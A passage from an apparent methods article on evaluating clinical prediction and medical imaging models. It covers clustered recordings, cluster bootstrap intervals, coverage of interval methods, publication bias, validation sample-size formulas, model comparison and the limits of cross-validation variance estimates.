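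Let ρ be the correlation between the results, right or wrong, for two recordings from the same patient. It concerns the model's errors, so it can differ from the correlation between the recordings themselves. Now add up the results for one patient's m recordings. The variance of the total contains m variances of p(1 − p), one for each recording, and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair. Together they come to mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent recordings would give only mp(1 − p), so the dependence multiplies the variance by

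design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent records that would be equally informative. It equals the number of records divided by the design effect. With 50 recordings per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 2,000 recordings are therefore as informative as about 78 independent ones, and the correct 95 per cent interval is ±7.9 points instead of ±1.6. The narrower interval would contain the true accuracy only about 30 per cent of the time.

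| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% interval at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 339 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.5 | 78 | ±7.9 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±11.1 points |

Even a weak correlation matters when each patient has many recordings. Recording the same patients for longer soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of patients divided by the correlation ρ. In the main example, this limit is 80. Five recordings per patient would give an effective sample size of 67, and the other 45 add only about 12.

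The calculation assumes that every patient contributes equally. If a few patients supply most of the records, the effective sample size is even smaller. In the blood-pressure data, for example, one person had 3,689 ECGs.

Researchers can also combine each patient's 50 recordings into one prediction. They then have 40 independent results and, at 85 per cent accuracy, an interval of ±11 points. This is wider than ±7.9 points, but it applies to the share of patients the model gets right rather than the share of recordings.

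A reader needs to know the number of patients to make any of these corrections. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) reviewed 264 studies and found that 46 gave only the number of recordings, images or signals.

### Resampling whole patients

The design effect requires an estimate of ρ, and the formula above applies to accuracy but not to the AUC or balanced accuracy. The cluster bootstrap avoids both difficulties. It imitates repeating the study with new test patients by drawing patients repeatedly from the test set. In the hypothetical study, it works as follows:

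1. Draw 40 patients at random from the 40 test patients, returning each one before the next draw. Some patients will come up twice or more, and typically 14 or 15 will not come up at all.
2. Take all 50 recordings of every patient drawn. If a patient came up twice, include that patient's recordings twice.
3. Calculate the score on these 2,000 recordings. The model and its predictions stay the same.
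4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 scores. The values that cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5 per cent are the ends of the 95 per cent interval.

The important choice in step 1 is to draw patients rather than recordings. If the researchers drew 2,000 individual recordings instead, nearly every resample would contain recordings from all 40 patients in almost the same proportions, so the scores would vary far too little. Suppose the model is right about every recording from 34 patients and wrong about every recording from the other six. Drawing recordings gives an interval of about ±1.6 points, while drawing patients gives about ±11, the same as for 40 patients with one recording each.

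The method has limits in small test sets. If only two of the 40 patients had the disease, about 13 per cent of the resamples would contain neither, and their AUC would be undefined. Resampling also cannot produce kinds of patient missing from the test set. Because the model stays fixed, the interval covers only the choice of test patients, not how much the model would have changed with different training patients. This is one reason why cross-validation needs other methods.

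Readers usually cannot do this calculation themselves. A bootstrap requires the model's result for each person in the test set, which papers seldom include (*Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, 2023).

### Which interval methods work in small test sets

In small test sets, many methods give 95 per cent intervals that contain the true score in fewer than 95 per cent of studies. André and colleagues measured this percentage, called coverage, for the methods that medical imaging researchers use most. They began with real results from 12 classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour. They had 19 trained models for each task, which made 456 combinations of model and task.

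For each combination, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's results and treated it as the whole population, so that they knew the true score. They then drew artificial test sets from it, usually 10,000 at each size. Each set had between 10 and 250 cases, and sometimes more. They used each method to calculate an interval from each test set, and counted how many intervals contained the true score.

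The comparison included three versions of the bootstrap. The percentile version takes its limits from the sorted scores, as in step 5 above. The basic version reflects those limits around the observed score. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version adjusts the cut-off points for bias and skew. The table shows where the choice of method mattered most.

| Score | More reliable | Less reliable |
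|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wilson, especially up to about 25 cases | Wald |
| Mean overlap between predicted and true outlines | t interval with about 10 cases; BCa does as well from about 50 | Basic bootstrap |
| Median overlap | Percentile bootstrap | BCa bootstrap |
| AUC | BCa bootstrap in small test sets | Basic bootstrap |
| Average precision, averaged over the diagnoses | Basic bootstrap | Percentile and BCa bootstrap |

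With ten cases, typical coverage for accuracy was close to 95 per cent for the Wilson interval, 91 for the percentile bootstrap and 88 for BCa. Above about 25 cases, the methods differed too little to matter much. Even with good coverage, a tiny test set is not informative, because the typical interval for a classification score with ten cases was about 50 percentage points wide.

BCa fails more seriously for the median, because its coverage fell as the test sets grew. BCa calculates its correction by leaving out one case at a time. This can move the median to only a few possible values, so the correction is based on almost no information. BCa is also the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library, so researchers may use it without choosing it. André and colleagues found the percentile version the most dependable overall.

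Reliable confidence intervals are harder to get for some scores than for others, whatever the method. Percentile bootstrap intervals for accuracy reached about 94 per cent coverage with roughly 50 cases, but those for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many. Balanced accuracy gives each diagnosis equal weight, and the rarer ones may have only a handful of cases. With 50 test cases, all the severe failures for accuracy, and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy, occurred in data sets with groups of unequal size.

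The study did not test the Hanley-McNeil formula or other methods specific to the AUC, and it used only independent cases. André and colleagues note that an ordinary interval will generally be too narrow when several images come from one patient, but they left that problem for separate research. It probably matters more than the choice of interval method. Coverage differed by about 7 points between Wilson and BCa with ten independent cases, whereas treating recordings as patients in the example above reduced it from 95 to 30 per cent.

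### How selective publication turns imprecision into overstatement

Published scores from small test sets are too high on average if researchers and journals favour good scores, even though a small test set does not itself bias a score.

Suppose many teams each test a model on 40 patients, every model has a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and teams publish only if they score at least 80 per cent. About one team in nine will reach that score by luck. The average published accuracy will be 82 per cent, 12 points too high, even if no team has made an error. Confidence intervals do not solve the problem, because only 79 per cent of the published Wilson intervals will contain the true value, and the rest will lie above it. With 400 test patients per team, almost no team would reach 80 per cent.

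In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) showed how widely scores from small test sets can vary. They had brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with depression, and their model was 61 per cent accurate on the full data. They then tested one trained model on many small random groups. In groups of 20, its accuracy ranged from 35 to 95 per cent and was 70 per cent or more in 30 per cent of the groups. In groups of 100, it ranged from 51 to 79 per cent and was 70 per cent or more in 13 per cent of the groups.

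The last figure is higher than chance alone would readily explain, because a model with a true accuracy of 61 per cent should score 70 per cent or more in only about 4 per cent of test sets of 100 people. Flint and colleagues drew all these groups from the same 300 people, who may have been easier to classify than average.

They also ran the opposite experiment, varying the training set and testing every model on 300 people. None of the models trained on 20 or 100 people scored above 70 per cent, so the very high scores came from small test sets, not small training sets. This fits the results of a 2018 competition on the same collection of scans, in which 49 teams reached only 60 to 65 per cent on a large independent test set, although smaller published studies had reported 80 per cent or more. Flint and colleagues suggest publication bias as part of the reason for this gap, but their experiment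 shows only how much scores vary by chance, not whether journals favoured the high ones.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, had already found signs of such selection. In data from several reviews of brain-imaging studies, reported accuracy generally fell as the number of participants rose, although more training data should improve a model. The typical study had fewer than 100 observations. Varoquaux acknowledged that accuracy might instead fall because larger studies include more varied patients and scanners, which makes the task harder. Few studies had tested this directly, but one on autism found that combining data from different sites improved the predictions.

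Selection can also happen inside one research team. Varoquaux took brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in half the sessions so that no model should have done better than 50 per cent. Almost 50 standard versions of the analysis gave cross-validated accuracies between 44 and 52 per cent on all 12 sessions, but with only four sessions, one version reached 71 per cent. A team that tried every version on those four sessions and reported the best would have published a false finding.

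More recently, *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* reported that body mass index explained at most 3.6 per cent of the variance in brain structure at any location in a sample of 3,401 scans. Without cross-validation, small samples gave figures as high as 53.5 per cent. The largest of many imprecise estimates is usually too large. These figures are not test-set scores, but a similar mechanism can inflate those too.

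The relation between sample size and published accuracy is less uniform in later reviews. Pinto Neto and Pinho found that accuracy in Parkinson's studies fell slightly as samples grew, with a rank correlation of −0.22 across 209 studies. The correlation was −0.38 among studies that used cross-validation and −0.01 among those with a single held-out test set. Selective publication alone does not readily explain that difference. A single test set usually contains fewer patients than cross-validation would score, so its results should vary more and give more opportunity for selective publication. Choosing settings by their cross-validated scores, or leakage between folds, might explain more of the difference. Pinto Neto and Pinho do not treat the correlation as causal, because small and large studies also differ in their data and tasks.

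Studies of plaque in the carotid arteries show the opposite pattern, with higher scores in larger samples. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* reports a pooled AUC of 0.97 for samples of at least 200 and 0.91 for smaller ones. Larger samples can produce better models, which may hide any effect of selection. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, the more precise studies also tended to report better scores. That review covers only 15 studies with very different results, and it could neither confirm nor exclude publication bias.

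*Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* found no clear difference between small and large studies, but it too had few studies to compare. Small samples remain common. Most of the studies in *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* had fewer than 100 participants, so if journals do favour high scores, there are still plenty for them to publish that arose by chance.

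## How many test patients are enough?

Researchers have often used the rule of thumb that a test set should contain at least 100 events, and ideally 200. How precise the results are with that many events depends on the model, the patients and the measure of performance.

### The rule of 100 events

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) studied how small test sets behave in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, using the records of more than two million patients from British general practices. They measured the performance of six published models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes, testing each on all the patients it applied to. There were at least 29,000 events among the patients for each model, so they could treat the results as the model's true performance.

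They then drew small test sets from the same records, fixing the number of events at 5, 10, 25 and so on up to 1,000, with 10,000 test sets at each size. For the model of cardiovascular risk in women, the true AUC, in a version of the measure for events that occur over time, was 0.79. With 100 events, more than 80 per cent of the test sets gave an AUC within 5 per cent of that value (about 0.75 to 0.83). The confidence intervals for the AUC became reliable as the number of events approached 200.

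Vergouwe and colleagues had already reached the same minimum, 100 events and 100 non-events, by a different calculation. They looked for the number of patients that would give a study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a set difference in performance, such as 0.1 in AUC. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) describes their work.

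Following the rule would have improved many studies. Collins and colleagues report that just under half of the external validations in one review had fewer than 100 events. They also cite a study with only one event, which reported an AUC of 1.00 with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00.

However, their own results already showed a weakness in the rule. On the full data, the cardiovascular model for women overestimated the highest risks. Test sets with 100 events showed some of this overestimation, but even those with 1,000 events did not show its full extent.

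### Why the number of events is not enough

A common measure of this kind of error is the calibration slope. Researchers convert each predicted risk p into log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and fit the equation

log odds of the outcome = α + β × predicted log odds

The slope β should be 1. If it is 0.8 and α is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90 per cent have a real risk of 85 per cent, and those with a predicted risk of 10 per cent have a real risk of 15 per cent. Overfitted models typically have slopes below 1 because their predictions are too extreme.

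Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated test sets for perfectly calibrated models, varying the number of events, how common the outcome was and how widely the predicted log odds were spread. With an outcome rate of about 5 per cent and log odds with a standard deviation of 1, 100 events gave an interval for the calibration slope of about 0.8 to 1.2. With a common outcome, the same precision needed more than 300 events. When the predictions hardly differed between patients (a standard deviation of 0.2), the interval was more than 1 wide even with 500 events.

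The number of test patients needed depends on the outcome rate and the spread of predicted risks. Observing 100 events takes 2,000 patients if the outcome rate is 5 per cent, but only 200 if it is 50 per cent. The spread matters because the calibration slope describes how outcomes change as predictions change. If all patients have nearly the same predicted risk, the data contain little information about the slope.

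Snell and colleagues recommend simulating the planned study. Researchers assume a distribution of predictions, generate many test sets of a given size, and average the widths of the resulting confidence intervals. They adjust the size until the intervals are narrow enough. For a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, a test set with 100 patients with a clot gave an AUC interval 0.09 wide but a calibration slope interval 0.46 wide. Narrowing the slope interval to 0.2 took 2,430 patients, of whom 531 had a clot.

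The rule can also require a larger test set than necessary. Pavlou and colleagues derived formulas for the same problem and applied them to models with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.85 and outcome rates from 5 to 30 per cent. These models needed 60 to 170 events for a standard error below 0.025 in the AUC, and 40 to 280 events for one below 0.15 in the calibration slope.

### Choosing the precision first

Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, replaced most of the simulation with formulas. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, explain the method for a wider medical audience:

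1. Choose an acceptable width for the 95 per cent interval of each measure: the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration slope, the AUC and, if doctors will act on the predictions, the net benefit.
2. Estimate how common the outcome will be, how the predictions will be distributed and how well the model will perform. The study that developed the model is the usual source.
3. Calculate the number of patients needed for each measure.
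4. Use the largest of these numbers.

**Observed/expected ratio.** This is the number of events in the test set divided by the sum of the predicted risks. If a proportion φ of patients have the outcome, n patients will have nφ events on average, with a standard deviation of √(nφ(1 − φ)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error, which is approximately the standard error (SE) of the ratio's logarithm:

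SE = √((1 − φ) ÷ (nφ))

Solving for n gives

n = (1 − φ) ÷ (φ × SE²)

A standard error of 0.051 corresponds to an interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 around a ratio of 1. If 10 per cent of patients have the outcome, the study needs 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.051²), or about 3,460 patients, with 346 events. If half have the outcome, 385 patients are enough.

For a rare outcome, this target may be stricter than necessary. If the expected rate is 10 per cent, a 10 per cent error is only one percentage point. With a standard error of 0.175, the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.41 and the study needs 294 patients. The observed rate could then be as high as 14 per cent when the model predicts 10 per cent. Whether that is acceptable is a clinical judgement.

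**Calibration slope.** The formula of Riley and colleagues can be written as

n = 1 ÷ (SE² × w × V)

Here w is the average of p(1 − p) over all patients, and V is the variance of the predicted log odds, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p). If the predictions are close together, V is small and n is large, as in the simulations. For the thrombosis model, w is 0.129 and V is 1.24, so a standard error of 0.051 requires about 2,407 patients, very close to the 2,430 from simulation.

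**AUC.** The calculation uses a formula closely related to the Hanley-McNeil formula and increases the number of patients until the confidence interval is narrow enough. An interval 0.1 wide requires 1,154 patients if the AUC is 0.7 and 10 per cent of patients have the outcome, but 302 if the AUC is 0.8 and 50 per cent have it.

**Net benefit.** Suppose that doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least t. The net benefit is

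net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

True positives are treated patients who have the outcome, and false positives are treated patients who do not. A threshold of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments to find one case, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. At this threshold, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, a net benefit of 0.443. Treating every woman would have given 0.428. Compared with treating everyone, using the model is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no additional false positives.

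Dividing the net benefit by φ gives a standardised version with a maximum of 1. Its formula for n uses the sensitivity Se (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags) and the specificity Sp (the share without it whom the model does not flag):

n = [Se(1 − Se) ÷ φ + k²Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − φ) + k²(1 − Sp)² ÷ (φ(1 − φ))] ÷ SE²

where k = (1 − φ)t ÷ (φ(1 − t)).

Riley and colleagues apply the whole method to a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They assume that 43 per cent will deteriorate and that the model's AUC is 0.77.

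| Measure | Target width of interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, threshold 10% | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Standardised net benefit, threshold 30% | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients. If the researchers expect 5 per cent to have missing data, they should recruit 999.

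The figure of 38 patients is misleading on its own. At a low threshold, a model flags nearly everyone with the outcome, so its net benefit varies little from sample to sample. But treating everyone works almost as well at such a threshold. For ADNEX, the standardised net benefit is 0.91 for the model and 0.88 for treating every woman, a difference far too small to detect with an interval 0.2 wide. Riley and colleagues suggest aiming for a narrower interval when treating everyone is a serious alternative.

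The number of patients needed can also depend heavily on the assumed distribution of the model's predictions. For a model of heart valve failure, which occurred in 1.8 per cent of patients, estimating the calibration slope required 9,835 patients. When Riley and colleagues instead assumed a normal distribution that looked right on a published graph, the number fell to 4,555. That distribution implied an outcome rate of 5 per cent, so checking it against the known rate would have revealed the mistake.

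### What calibration looks like with 100 patients

A target for the calibration slope is hard to judge because few people have an intuition for log odds, so Riley and colleagues recommend drawing the calibration curves that a study of the planned size might produce. To show the problem with small studies, they simulated 100 studies of the covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. They generated each patient's outcome at random from the predicted risk, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30 per cent had exactly a 30 per cent chance of deteriorating. For each study, they fitted a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk.

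The model was perfectly calibrated by construction, so every curve should have followed the diagonal. Instead, the observed risks on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30 per cent at predicted risks below 5 per cent, and from about 60 to 100 per cent at a predicted risk of 90 per cent. A team with only one of these studies could easily have concluded that the model was dangerously wrong, or tried to correct a fault that did not exist.

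Larger studies reduced the spread, with diminishing returns:

| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20–25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15–20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5–15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5–10 points |

Riley and colleagues consider 949 patients a sensible compromise. Narrowing the target for the slope interval from 0.3 to 0.2, as in the last row, more than doubles the number of patients needed but improves the curves only slightly.

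### Comparing two models

A test set large enough to estimate one model's performance may be far too small to show that another model is better. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical image computing. More than 80 per cent contained a claim that a new method outperformed earlier ones. Only 13 per cent of the classification papers supported this claim with a significance test. Among the classification papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 500 images. The median difference in accuracy was 0.01, or five images out of 500.

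For 43 classification papers with enough detail, the researchers estimated the probability that the second-best method was really at least as good as the best. This probability was above 5 per cent in 86 per cent of the papers, and above 30 per cent in 58 per cent. For a gain of 0.01, a test set would need at least eight times the median number of images, or about 4,000, to bring the probability below 5 per cent.

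The calculation depends on how often the two models are right about the same images. Suppose that model A is 86 per cent accurate, model B is 85 per cent accurate, and both are right about 80 per cent of the images. Images that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference, so all the uncertainty comes from the rest. If, out of n images, only A is right about a images and only B is right about b images, the standard error of A's lead, counted in images, is √(a + b − (a − b)² ÷ n).

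| | 500 images | 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 30 | 240 |
| Only B is right | 25 | 200 |
| Lead of A | 5 | 40 |
| Standard error of the lead | 7.4 | 21 |
| Probability that B is at least as good | 25% | 3% |

If the researchers had tested each model on a different set of 500 images, the standard error would have been 11 images instead of 7.4, because one set might have been easier than the other, as with the retinal photographs. Using the same images reduces the standard error more when the models' correct answers overlap more, and not at all when their errors are unrelated.

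The papers did not report this overlap, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from five networks on 12 other imaging tasks. Their conclusion held when they used lower or higher values from the same data. If a claim has a 30 per cent probability of being false, the new method is still more likely to be better than not. But the calculation treats images as independent, so the test set would usually have to be even larger where several images come from one patient.

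The same principle applies to the AUC. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, give the variance of the difference as

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance between the two AUC estimates is typically positive when both models are tested on the same patients and zero when they are tested on different patients. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.063, as in the earlier example with 20 events and 80 non-events. The standard error of the difference is then 0.089 with different patients, and 0.040 with the same patients if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8.

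Researchers planning such a study therefore need to know more than the difference they expect. The free web tool by Grolleau and colleagues simulates test sets of a chosen size, either from pilot data or from an assumed distribution of both models' predictions, and counts how often the difference is statistically significant. Grolleau and colleagues recommend the size at which this happens in 80 per cent of simulations.

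### Uncertain assumptions, subgroups and repeated records

All these formulas use only predictions and outcomes, so they apply to neural networks as well as regression models, provided the model gives a risk for each patient. But they require a guess at the performance the study is supposed to measure. The sample sizes they give also produce the intended interval width only on average, so a particular study may well end up with a wider interval.

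*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by replacing the single guess with a range of plausible values. For the covid-19 model, with slightly different inputs from those above, the standard method required 1,056 patients, while a 90 per cent chance of meeting every target required 1,181.

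They also calculated what the additional patients would be worth to a hospital deciding whether to use the model. Without the target for the calibration slope, 522 patients were enough. Going from 522 to 1,181 brought an expected gain in net benefit of only 8.8 per cent, so they recommended the smaller study. They were assuming that doctors would use the model to make one decision at a risk threshold of 20 per cent. If doctors also tell patients their individual risks, precise calibration is worth more.

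The same calculations work within subgroups, but the total number of patients needed rises quickly. If a study needs 949 patients in each subgroup and one subgroup makes up 10 per cent of the population, researchers would have to recruit about 9,490 patients overall, unless they recruited a larger share of patients from that subgroup.

Adding test patients is not always the best way to reduce the uncertainty in a model's score. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that a different sample of training patients would have produced a somewhat different model. They divide the variance of a score into a part due to the training sample and a part due to the limited test set. In their case study, the training sample accounted for 78 per cent of the variance of the calibration slope but only 12 per cent for the Brier score, the average squared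 difference between predicted risk and outcome (counted as 0 or 1).

Even an unlimited test set would therefore have reduced the total standard error of the slope by only about 12 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the Brier score. Researchers who want to know how good their method of building models is need the total standard error, but a hospital that will use one finished model unchanged needs only the part due to the test set.

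When patients contribute several records each, the design effect from the previous section can be turned into a planning formula. If a study would need n independent records, and each patient contributes m records whose results have a correlation of ρ, it needs

patients = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

For an accuracy of 85 per cent with an interval of ±5 points, n is 196. With 50 recordings per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the hypothetical study would need 100 test patients and 5,000 recordings. If it combined each patient's recordings into one prediction, it would need 196 patients. It could then also use the formulas for the AUC and calibration, with n as the number of patients.

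### When there are not enough patients

In the hypothetical study, 40 per cent of patients have the disease. Estimating the observed/expected ratio with an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 would require 577 test patients, and estimating an AUC of 0.80 with an interval of ±0.05 would require 315. The researchers have 40 test patients, and even all 200 patients in the study would be too few for either estimate.

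Researchers can find this out before they begin. For a data set of fixed size, Riley and colleagues recommend running the calculation in reverse to find the expected width of each interval, which also helps a funder decide whether the data are worth buying. If one source is too small, they suggest combining data from several studies, practices or hospitals. But the pooled score is an average, so a model can score well overall while failing at one hospital. Researchers should record each patient's site and evaluate the model separately at sites with enough patients.

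Earlier studies can supply some of the missing information too. In the covid-19 example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that existing knowledge of the outcome rate provided as much information as data from 281 new patients. Researchers normally use such knowledge to plan a study and then leave it out of the analysis. Including it would narrow the intervals, but only if the new patients resemble the earlier ones.

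If none of this is possible, the researchers can still report the interval and limit their claim to what it supports. With 40 test patients and an AUC of 0.80, the interval of 0.65 to 0.95 excludes 0.5, so they can say that the model ranks patients from these two clinics better than chance, but not that it ranks them well. They also cannot say that its predicted risks are accurate, because even with a perfect observed/expected ratio of 1, the interval would run from 0.68 to 1.46.

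## Can cross-validation make up for having few patients?

Cross-validation lets the researchers in the hypothetical study test on all 200 patients instead of 40, scoring each patient using a model that was not trained on that patient. At an accuracy of 85 per cent, 200 independent results would give a 95 per cent interval of ±4.9 points, compared with ±11 points for the single test set.

The study still has only 200 patients, which is too few for a precise AUC. The results from the five folds are also not independent. Any two of the five training sets share 120 of their 160 patients, and every patient tested in one fold helps train the models for the other four. The interval of ±4.9 points is therefore usually too narrow, and it is hard to say by how much.

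### Which model the score describes

After cross-validation, researchers usually train a final model on all 200 patients. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, the cross-validated score is closer to the average performance of models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of patients than to that of the final model.

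Two studies could have patients with identical predictor values but different outcomes, because outcomes are partly random. Under the conditions of the proof, the cross-validated error from the first study estimates the error of that study's model no better than it estimates the error of the second study's model. If the first study happened to produce an unusually good model, its cross-validated error would not show it.

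The distinction matters little when there are many patients for each parameter, because models trained on different samples are then nearly the same. In a small study, a hospital needs to test a particular model on new patients to find out how good it is. A single held-out test set does measure that model's performance, provided the researchers do not retrain it on all the data afterwards.

### No unbiased estimate of the variance

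To calculate a confidence interval, researchers need the variance of the cross-validated score. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula based on the errors from one run gives an unbiased estimate of it for every kind of data. With n patients in total and f patients in each fold, the variance is

variance = [σ² + (f − 1)ω + (n − f)γ] ÷ n

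- σ² is the variance of one patient's error.
- ω is the covariance between the errors of two patients in the same fold, who are scored by the same model.
- γ is the covariance between the errors of two patients in different folds, whose models share training data.

The usual calculation assumes that ω and γ are zero. If both instead correspond to a correlation of only 0.01, the variance with 200 patients is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99 times as large, and the interval grows from ±4.9 to ±8.6 points.

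Researchers cannot tell from the differences between the fold scores how much the average score would vary in other studies. If the 200 patients happen to produce unusually good models, all five scores tend to rise together, because the training sets are drawn from the same patients. The researchers have only one average, and they cannot estimate its variation from a single number.

The proof shows that an unbiased estimate of the variance would have to be a weighted sum of products of two errors. The expected value of each product is the square of the unknown true average error plus σ², ω or γ, depending on the kind of product. To give the right variance, the total weights on the three kinds must be 1/n, (f − 1)/n and (n − f)/n, which add up to 1. But the weights must add up to 0 to cancel the unknown square, so no unbiased estimate exists.

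Using more folds or repeating the procedure with new random folds does not solve the problem, because the patients stay the same. The theorem still allows useful approximations, and estimates that are unbiased under additional assumptions. In simulations by Bengio and Grandvalet, the covariances mattered less in large samples when the data had no outliers. With outliers, γ contributed about as much to the variance as σ² did, even in their larger samples.

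### How often the usual intervals fail

Bates and colleagues simulated studies with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* also reports poor coverage for a common type of survival model.

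Roth tested such intervals on real data, using the 2,047 public data sets from the duplicated-rows experiment described earlier. These are tables with two outcome classes and at least 100 rows, mostly from the online repository OpenML. The median data set has 1,901 rows and 18 features. Roth set aside half the rows of each, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the interval contained the AUC from the rows set aside.

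The simplest interval takes the standard deviation of the five fold scores, divides it by √5 and multiplies by 1.96. It contained the reference AUC only 55 per cent of the time instead of 95. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t distribution for five scores, raised this to 70 per cent. Roth then compared more methods, with three runs of cross-validation per data set:

| Method | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
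|---|---|---|
| Simplest interval | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| With the t distribution | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| With a correction for overlapping training sets | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Cross-validation repeated on 500 bootstrap samples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Standard deviation of the fold scores, not divided by the square root of their number | 87.4% | 86.5% |

These percentages probably make the intervals look worse than they are, because the reference AUC is also an estimate. It comes from as many rows as the cross-validated score, so it should be about equally imprecise. Even if the fold scores were independent, the simplest interval would then contain the reference only about 76 per cent of the time, and the t interval about 88 per cent. Roughly half of the shortfall from 95 to 55 per cent can therefore be explained without any overlap between training sets.

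This may also be why coverage was no better in large data sets. It was 57 per cent in those with fewer than 200 rows and 56 per cent in those with 5,000 or more, although the effect of overlap should usually fade as data sets grow. The reference stays about as imprecise as the score it is compared with, whatever the size of the data set. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark of interval methods, also rates a correction for overlap more favourably, listing it among the methods that work well.

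Roth attributes the 22.4 per cent for decision trees to their instability, but leakage is another likely cause. A bootstrap sample contains copies of the same row, and cross-validation can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. In Roth's own experiment with duplicates, decision trees gained the most from this leakage.

Roth recommends the last method in the table. It has the best coverage, but the width of its interval depends on the number of folds, which is arbitrary. With ten folds instead of five, each fold has half as many patients, so the fold scores vary more and the interval is about 1.4 times as wide for the same data. The collection also contains few data sets like the hypothetical study, since Roth treated all rows as independent and notes that it includes no medical records.

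Bates and colleagues instead propose repeating the whole cross-validation on many subsets of the data to estimate its error directly. The method's coverage was close to the intended level in many of their examples. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) notes that the method takes a lot of computation, because it runs cross-validation many times and each run trains many models. Bates and colleagues call their method "nested cross-validation", but it is different from the procedure of that name for choosing settings, described below.

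### Testing one patient at a time

Leave-one-patient-out cross-validation uses as many folds as there are patients. In the hypothetical study, this would mean training 200 models, each on 199 patients, and testing each on the patient left out. The method appeals to researchers with very few patients because each model trains on nearly all the data. The prostate-biopsy study described earlier used it with nine patients.

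In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Varoquaux called leave-one-out the norm in medical imaging, but considered it a mistake to think that many folds make up for tiny test sets. Varoquaux recommended testing on 10 to 20 per cent of the data instead and repeating the split many times. Little also objected that leave-one-patient-out scores vary widely, because patients differ and studies often have few of them.

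Recent theory supports only part of this criticism. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derived an exact formula for the variance of cross-validated scores. For measures that average over cases, such as the Brier score, the main part of the variance does not depend on the number of folds. Under reasonable conditions on the model, leave-one-out has the smallest variance. Each of its folds tests only one patient and gives a very imprecise result, but the average covers all 200 patients, as it does with five folds. The variation that Little described comes largely from having few patients, which affects every method.

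The objection is much stronger for the AUC, which compares patients with and without the disease. A single held-out patient cannot provide a comparison, so researchers have to pool predictions from different models, which can give a badly wrong AUC. Suppose 80 of 200 patients have the disease, and a useless model predicts the same risk for everyone, equal to the share of training patients who have it. When a patient with the disease is left out, 79 of the other 199 have it, so the model predicts 39.7 per cent. When a healthy patient is left out, 80 of the other 199 have it, so the model predicts 40.2 per cent. Every healthy patient therefore gets a higher predicted risk than every sick one, and the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

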